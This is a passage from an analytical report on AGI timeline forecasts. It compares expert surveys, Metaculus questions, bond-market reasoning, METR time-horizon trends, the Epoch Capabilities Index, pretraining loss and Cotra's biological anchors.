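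LEAP first asked for AGI dates in its eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert's date for this, assuming it happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

The widely quoted 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying by 80% puts it back:

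| By the end of | Expert forecast, assuming arrival before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

By this calculation, the overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The result is approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

Panelists are also forecasting one another's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks her colleagues will take five years to admit it has arrived, should answer 2040. An earlier LEAP question caused similar confusion. It described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best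 match for reality. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, pointed out that a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote may have a far higher than 55% chance of winning, and the institute corrected its wording.

A panel has an advantage over a series of surveys because it can follow the same people. Sarma and colleagues think repeated panels may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. In the 2026 survey, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for a second time. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters probably also consider AGI by mid-century more likely than they used to. In a 2022 tournament they gave a 20.5%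 chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2050. Their 2026 answers imply about 40% by 2047, though for a different milestone.

### Why AI companies expect it sooner

*Introducing LEAP* collects the dates that company leaders gave in 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis said five to ten years, possibly closer to five.

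Definitions can't explain most of the difference from 2050. LEAP's milestone is demanding, but so is being better than almost everyone at almost everything.

Company staff use models before release, so they may know something that outsiders don't. If so, LEAP's industry members should expect faster progress than its economists. In the first three surveys, only 32 of 408 comparisons between expert groups (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is weaker evidence against an insider advantage than it looks, because only 20 of the 76 industry members work for the five leading companies that the institute names, and the surveys could miss a moderate difference between so small a group and the rest. Industry people were also the hardest to recruit, and only 57 of the 1,640 on the institute's list took part.

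Company leaders also have reasons to give early dates, which help them raise money and hire. People who think AGI is 25 years away are also less likely to start a company to build it. This doesn't make the leaders wrong, and Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026 they were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

The LEAP answers also predate the autumn's models and mathematical proofs. In the spring, the median expert thought AI would not complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time until 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups evidently expected a long gap between AI doing a programmer's day of work and AI outperforming professionals in every desk job. The dispute depends more on the length of that gap than on who has seen the latest model.

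### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Its users have been forecasting AGI since January 2020, when Anthony (2020) posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Barnett (2020) posted a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, that August.

For the easier question, a single system has to pass several tests under the rules published by Metaculus (2023). These include a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot contest. The system must also match a good student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

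Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the rules for the harder question. One system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges are trying to expose it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions;
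- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The model car task makes this the only prominent AGI forecast with an explicit robotics test, so even a highly intelligent system would fail if it couldn't control a pair of robotic hands.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Not yet asked |
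| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The 2020 figure comes from The Decoder, which also reported a later median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the first forecasts. When someone opened *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on the betting market Manifold, the median for weakly general AI was even earlier, at October 18, 2025. The question was still open after that date.

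The median forecast for the harder question was April 2030 in Metaculus figures from February 2025, had moved more than three years later by that autumn, and was April 2030 again in early December 2026. A later median can mean only that time has passed without AGI, as it did for Omar, but the return to 2030 suggests that forecasters were impressed by the evidence of 2026. The number of forecasters also grew from about 1,500 to 1,900, so new participants may account for some of the movement. Forecasters still disagree widely. When the median was November 2030, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

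On Manifold, where people bet with play money, a copy of the harder question has shown an expected date of 2036. That figure is an average, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the Metaculus median.

### How a question can go wrong

A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to learn a job over several months, because none of the tests covers that. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that whatever settles the harder question won't really be AGI. Only seven people had traded in that market, so the estimate is weak evidence, but their worry is reasonable. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* repeats the rules. A credible statement from the developer that its system could pass is enough, even without a public demonstration, and a small committee can vote on disputed cases.

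The opposite failure is at least as likely. AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests and to admit to being AI, so a judge could expose a model by asking it to break its rules. A company would have to build a special version to win, and it would gain little by doing so. It also has little reason to make its best model play Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s video game. One Manifold trader bet against weak AGI because of that game and the requirement for a single unified system. The Loebner Prize has stopped running, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

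A forecaster who expects delays in running the tests should give a later date than she would for the ability itself. The Metaculus medians therefore reflect expectations about both AI progress and whether anyone will run the tests.

Metaculus has also asked how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will arrive. The median is 28 months, and the middle half of the forecast runs from eight months to almost ten years.

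### Selection by belief

In February 2026 the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, surveyed its participants, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their views differ from those of the 2,778 researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The 27 months between the surveys could explain some of the difference, but the choice of people probably matters more. Many people work on AI safety because they already believe that very powerful AI may come soon and go badly, so it is not very surprising that the field's leaders believe this.

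The leaders may still be right, since people who study a danger full-time learn things about it. But their agreement adds little evidence, because they read and talk to one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all of them specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, the gap can't be used to infer what the average specialist or superforecaster believes, but it shows that a panel's estimate can change by a factor of more than 150 depending on who its members are.

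LEAP offers a partial test of this effect. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good, and many of its members worry about advanced AI. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of their respondents had ties to it, compared with 14% of the people they had invited. To restore the original share by weighting for this trait alone, they would have to count each of these respondents about 0.42 times as much as each of the others. When the team reweighted the answers for this and other traits, such as age and employment at a top AI company, the overall results barely changed. Reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. For example, if economists who find AI exciting are more likely to accept the invitation, giving economists more weight won't correct that bias.

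### What long-term interest rates imply

Bond investors don't choose to take part in an AI survey, and they have far more at stake than a panelist. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that their beliefs about AI should be visible in real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. In outline:

1. If investors expect AI to make people much richer soon, they have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later.
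2. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money.
3. When people want to save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise.
4. Long-term real rates are low.
5. So investors don't expect either outcome soon.

In the standard economic model, the real rate is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *h*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the yearly growth of their consumption, *θ* is how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. A small group of 35 Metaculus forecasters put world economic growth five years after AGI at about 7.4% a year, which would raise it to 8.4%. If investors were sure this growth would start in ten years, a 30-year bond should pay the average of ten years at 3% and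 twenty at 8.4%, or 6.6%.

Actual rates have been far lower. Inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid roughly 1.5% above inflation in early 2023 and about 2.5% in 2025. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors are badly underestimating it. Anyone who believes investors are underestimating it can bet on rising rates, but may wait years for others to agree, and gains nothing if the catastrophe comes first.

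Their first conclusion is too strong, because a possibility that investors take seriously but think unlikely has little effect on bond prices. An inflation-adjusted promise of one dollar in 30 years is worth 41 cents today at an interest rate of 3% and 15 cents at 6.6%. If investors give the AI boom a 20% chance, the promise is worth about 36 cents, equivalent to a rate of only 3.5%. Changes in government borrowing could easily hide that half-point increase. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth within a decade, but they are compatible with LEAP's 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They are also compatible with the Metaculus date if a system could complete the tasks in that question, such as building a model Ferrari and passing exams, without transforming the economy.

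Other critics reject the first two steps. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean either more of what people already buy or things that money can't buy today. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for aging in 2040 has a good reason to save for it, which would push rates down. The step about extinction also assumes that people who expect doom will spend their savings, but many might instead plan for the case in which they survive. In theory the fear should still tilt them toward spending, since they enjoy what they buy now whether or not they survive, but it is doubtful that real households behave that way.

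Economists who have developed the argument generally agree with its direction. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) argues that beliefs about such AI should affect many decisions about the future, and therefore even the price of government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds a motive for building up wealth. In his model, AI takes over paid work, and each household's share of the AI labor depends on how rich it is when the technology arrives. Households compete for wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. They accept lower productive returns on their capital because owning it will secure them a larger share of the AI labor. The model predicts high rates well before any breakthrough, so the absence of such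 rates is evidence that few households expect this future or that few think about it.

Companies are investing enormous sums in AI. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Sarma and colleagues rightly treat such spending as a set of informed bets, but companies need not be betting on AGI, since a data center with enough customers can pay for itself by running ordinary chatbots and coding tools. The spending also makes interest rates harder to interpret. Companies that borrow to build data centers increase the demand for loans, which could raise rates even if no investor expects an economic explosion.

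## Extrapolation from measured trends

Surveys, panels and bond prices reflect what people believe about AI. Forecasters can also measure what AI systems do, repeat the measurement on each new model, and extend the trend. They still have to decide how far to extend it and which point on it counts as strong AI.

The most widely used trend is METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, which uses time horizons as an input to its models, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

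### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025. It describes an AI by the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects software tasks that a program can score, such as writing a function or training a classifier.
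2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours.
3. It gives an AI model the same instructions and a set of tools, and runs it six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
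5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* sets how much harder longer tasks are. Every doubling of the length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A curve through those two points multiplies the odds by about 0.57 with each doubling, which gives GPT-5 a 24% chance on a nine-hour task.

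A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A time horizon also doesn't mean the AI has an even chance on every task of that length. On METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a freelancer or a new hire, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

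### From an hour to a working year

In March 2025, METR found that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour, and that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

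If the doubling continues at a steady pace, the horizon after *t* months is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *h*₀ is the horizon today and *d* is the doubling time in months. The wait for a horizon of *h* is therefore *d* × log₂(*h*/*h*₀). A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times 27 hours. That is 2.63 doublings, which take 2.63 × 3.6 = 9.5 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times 27 hours, or 6.21 doublings, which take about 22 months.

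The forecast depends heavily on which years the forecaster uses to measure the pace. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a revision of the test, gave two faster rates for recent models.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Wait for a working month | Wait for a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 18 months | 43 months |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, as of January 2026 | 11 months | 27 months |
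| 2.9 months | Models since 2024, as of January 2026 | 8 months | 18 months |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 report | 9.5 months | 22 months |

Counting from November 2026, AI would reach a horizon of a working month between summer 2027 and late spring 2028, and a working year between spring 2028 and summer 2030.

A working month is much safer to forecast than a working year. Reaching a month takes fewer than three more doublings of the horizon, which has already doubled nearly five times since March 2025, though that count is approximate because the tasks changed. Reaching a year takes more than six, so a slight change in the pace of doubling makes a large difference to the date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, AI reaches a working month after 8.7 months and a working year after 17 months. If each doubling takes 10% more time, the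 waits are 10.3 months and 29 months.

Nobody has timed people on tasks that take a year. METR would have to pay several engineers to spend a year each on the same project, with no guarantee that any would finish. Year-long projects also tend to involve colleagues, changing goals and lessons learned along the way. METR leaves these out so that a program can score its tasks.

### Whether the trend will bend

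METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. The close fit is a good reason to use an exponential for the recent past, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential in its early part.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The two statisticians instead estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from the data. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much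 easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Outside that region METR's assumption held up fairly well, but the longest METR tasks are only about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that longer tasks follow the same relation. If tasks of 100 and 1,000 hours are about equally hard for AI, horizons could jump from one to the other within months. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere in between, horizons could stall even while the models keep improving.

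The cause of the recent speed-up also matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies were also relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Developers had not been training models for that setting.

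This suggests that some of the gain came from a new kind of practice. Companies could expand that practice very quickly while it was a small part of their budget, but they can't expand it as quickly once it is a large part, so the pace might slow toward its earlier level. However, AI now does a growing share of AI research, which pushes the pace up.

### Error bars on long tasks

METR's estimates have become less precise as the horizons have grown. The first four rows below come from METR's January 2026 revision, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

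| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon in this table is 55% longer than METR's first estimate for the same model. Between the two estimates, METR added, removed and corrected tasks.

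The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the benchmark was close to saturated. The best models could already do nearly everything in it, so it could barely distinguish between them. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but usable human times for only five of them, so the lengths of the rest were estimates. In May 2026 it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks. The harder tasks in the November report were meant to raise that limit.

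Forecasts by Cotra, who works at METR, show how easily a saturated test can mislead a forecaster. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours. Seven weeks later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 made that seem far too low, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast, but it used new, harder tasks, while she was forecasting for tasks like the old ones.

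The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large would move each forecast date by about four months, which is small compared with the effect of a bend in the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time might differ from the estimate.

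### Reliability and messy work

An even chance of success is useful when an answer is easy to check, because the user can try again, but much less useful for filing a tax return. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on each of five tasks will complete all five only about a third of the time. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so requiring 80% reliability mostly delays the dates. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was about five and a half times the 80% horizon, a difference of nearly two and a half doublings, or nine months at the latest pace. The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

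Messy work is a bigger problem for the extrapolation. METR has found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, but the horizons differ greatly between fields. AI agents also do worse on METR's messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

METR's November report included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These grades are too coarse to calculate a doubling time.

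Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He estimated the 80% time horizons of the companies' models on METR's test and compared them with the models' 80% horizons on real internal work. For the same model, the METR estimate was 33 times the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. For the best model available on September 1, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

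His 26.7 hours looks too high. METR's 27 hours in November was for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, as it was for GPT-5, it would be roughly five hours, still about 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of the remaining gap may come from requests no worker could satisfy, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of the requests at a company are impossible or too vague to satisfy, no model can succeed on 80% of all requests, however short they are.

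Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If AI improves as quickly at messy work as it does on METR's tasks, its performance on real work lags by about 18 months, and the extrapolation should start later but keep the same slope. Naam thinks the slope is wrong too, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. If he is right, the lag grows every month. Four months of data from one company are too little to settle this, but more data of the same kind could.

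### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any single set of tasks, because Epoch AI builds it from many benchmarks. Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it uses item-response theory, the method that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form, each model has an ability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*. The model's expected score on that benchmark is

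1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

and a computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 160 and steepness 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should get 27%, and one with an ability of 174 should get 80%. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together. When the best models reach full marks on an old benchmark, newer ones can still tell them apart.

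In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 11 its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied the record. At 14 points a year, the top score would be about 188 in November 2027 and 202 in November 2028. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, but one model is weak evidence that the slope has changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that progress on an internal index at Anthropic has also recently run at about twice its earlier rate.

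The drawback of the ECI's breadth is that its points, unlike hours of work, have no meaning outside the index. The scale's zero and the size of its points are arbitrary, so a score of 174 doesn't represent twice as much ability as 87. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from Epoch AI's work to six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

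### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Companies also measure a language model's loss, or log-perplexity, but they usually keep it secret. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens throughout the test text. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

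On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of its models' losses on text from its own code. In the post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that AI companies should adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

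In METR's analysis of the record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

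The speed-up is probably real, but the figure of seven is uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test text is small. Because that text is code, a company could also lower this loss by training on a larger share of code, without improving its models at anything else. Raschka would like the losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

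The loss also leaves out much of AI's progress. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over much the same period, METR's time horizons rose from a few minutes to several hours, mostly because of training done after pretraining. A forecaster in 2025 who had watched only the loss would have concluded that AI had almost stopped improving.

### No agreed finish line

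Even if all three trends continue exactly as measured, none of them gives a date for AGI, because nobody has established what time horizon, ECI score or loss a system must reach to qualify.

Pachocki comes closest to naming a value, expecting "further transformative capabilities" as the loss enters a range of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the 2026 pace, or in almost three years at the earlier pace. But "transformative" does not specify which capabilities, and Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Forecasts of the ECI have the same problem. A forecaster can say that the top score should pass 200 in late 2028, but not what a model with that score could do.

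Time horizons work better because people understand hours. One person might reasonably decide that strong AI needs a horizon of one working month, since few assignments run longer without a review, while another might insist on ten working years, enough for a major scientific project. Those thresholds differ by a factor of 120, but if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI would cross them only about 25 months apart. Even a large disagreement about the threshold would then change the forecast date only modestly.

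More seriously, a time horizon on METR's tasks might not establish AGI however long it is, because the tasks don't require the worker to learn a job over several months. Scribe, the imaginary slow learner, could have a horizon of ten working years on such tasks and still fail the definitions of AGI that require learning new skills.

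## Models based on computing power and research effort

A trend line shows how fast AI has improved but not what caused the improvement. If the main causes are computing power and research, a forecaster can estimate how much of each developers need to build strong AI and when they will have that much. A model built this way can account for a shortage of chips, or for AI that speeds up AI research, but it needs many more assumptions than a trend line.

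### Hardware that matches the brain

The earliest models of this kind compared computers with brains. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina's work with that of computer vision programs, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got about 10¹⁴. The two estimates differ by a factor of 200, which is less than eight doublings, so if computers double in speed every 18 months, the disagreement moves the predicted date by only about 11 years.

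According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach the human level by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In 1999 he moved his forecast to 2040. Kurzweil predicted 2029 and has kept to that date.

By 2013 the fastest supercomputer exceeded even Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody knew how to program it to think. Developers now produce capable programs by training them, which takes far more computation than running them. A better model therefore has to include an estimate of the computation needed for training.

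### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, attempted this in a report of more than 200 pages. It forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked people not to share the report's key graphs on social media because it might contain errors, but it still became the best-known AI forecast of its time.

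Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Project how much computation a dollar will buy in each future year.
4. Project how much a developer will spend on one training run.

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when a developer's budget buys enough computation to train it. The hard step is estimating how much computation that is, because nobody has trained such a system. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

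| Anchor | Training takes as much computation as... | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | a brain-sized network needs if each example lasts seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | the same network needs if each example lasts from minutes to days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | the same network needs if each example lasts from weeks to years | 15% |
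| Genome | a network needs if it has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | all animal nervous systems have performed since they first evolved | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra left the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹, or 10¹⁷ times as many. Training GPT-4 took roughly 20 times the lifetime figure, and the model did not cause a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so Cotra was right to give that anchor little weight.

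The three network anchors differ in how long the system must work before its performance can be scored. A model that predicts the next word can be scored immediately, but one that runs a company may have to work for months first. If each example takes a thousand times longer, training on the same number of examples takes a thousand times as much computation.

### A simplified version

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on its largest training run at the start of 2025, enough to buy 10²⁷ operations. Spending doubles every two years until it levels off at $256 billion. The number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and better algorithms double the value of each operation every 2.5 years.

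Forecasters call the combined result **effective compute**. In this example, it doubles 1.3 times a year (1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5). A system that needs 10³³ operations requires a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, which take about 15 years (20/1.3), so a developer can afford the system in 2040. After spending levels off in 2041, effective compute doubles only 0.8 times a year.

| Operations needed | Weight | Affordable in | Chance of arrival by then |
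|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 30% | 2032 | 30% |
| 10³³ | 30% | 2040 | 60% |
| 10³⁶ | 20% | 2052 | 80% |
| 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2073 | 90% |
| More than any of these | 10% | – | – |

The median is 2040. Cotra's version uses the same logic but spreads each anchor over a wide range of values, so her probability rises smoothly instead of in jumps. Her median was about 2050 until 2022, when she moved it to 2040. In 2023 she gave a median of 2036 for a somewhat different milestone, the automation of almost all remote work.

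The original date now looks too late partly because algorithms seem to have improved faster than Cotra assumed. She assumed they would halve the computation needed every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated that the halving time for language models had been about eight months. With that figure, effective compute in the example doubles 2.4 times a year, and a system that needs 10³³ operations becomes affordable in 2033 instead of 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

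### Whether biology is relevant

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the anchors are almost useless for forecasting. Brains and evolution use computation very differently from AI systems, so he saw no reason why the amounts should be similar. Knowing how much a horse eats would not have helped anyone predict how much fuel a car needs. He also expected new algorithms to change how much computation AI needs, in unpredictable ways.

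Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the anchors are more useful as rough bounds than as a precise estimate. This is a good defense of the upper bound, but it does little to support the median, which depends on the anchors in the middle. Human intelligence evolved without deliberate design, so engineers trying to build it should need less computation than evolution used. Even that bound isn't certain, because the evolution anchor counts only the computation done by nervous systems, and developers might also have to simulate part of the environment in which animals evolved.

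The way Cotra combined the anchors is also open to question. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* quotes the economist David Roodman, who reviewed the report before its release and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach. The report gives some weight to hypotheses that can't all be true, so the median depends on how much weight each one gets. In the simplified version, moving 20 percentage points of weight from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ is alone enough to change the median from 2040 to 2052.

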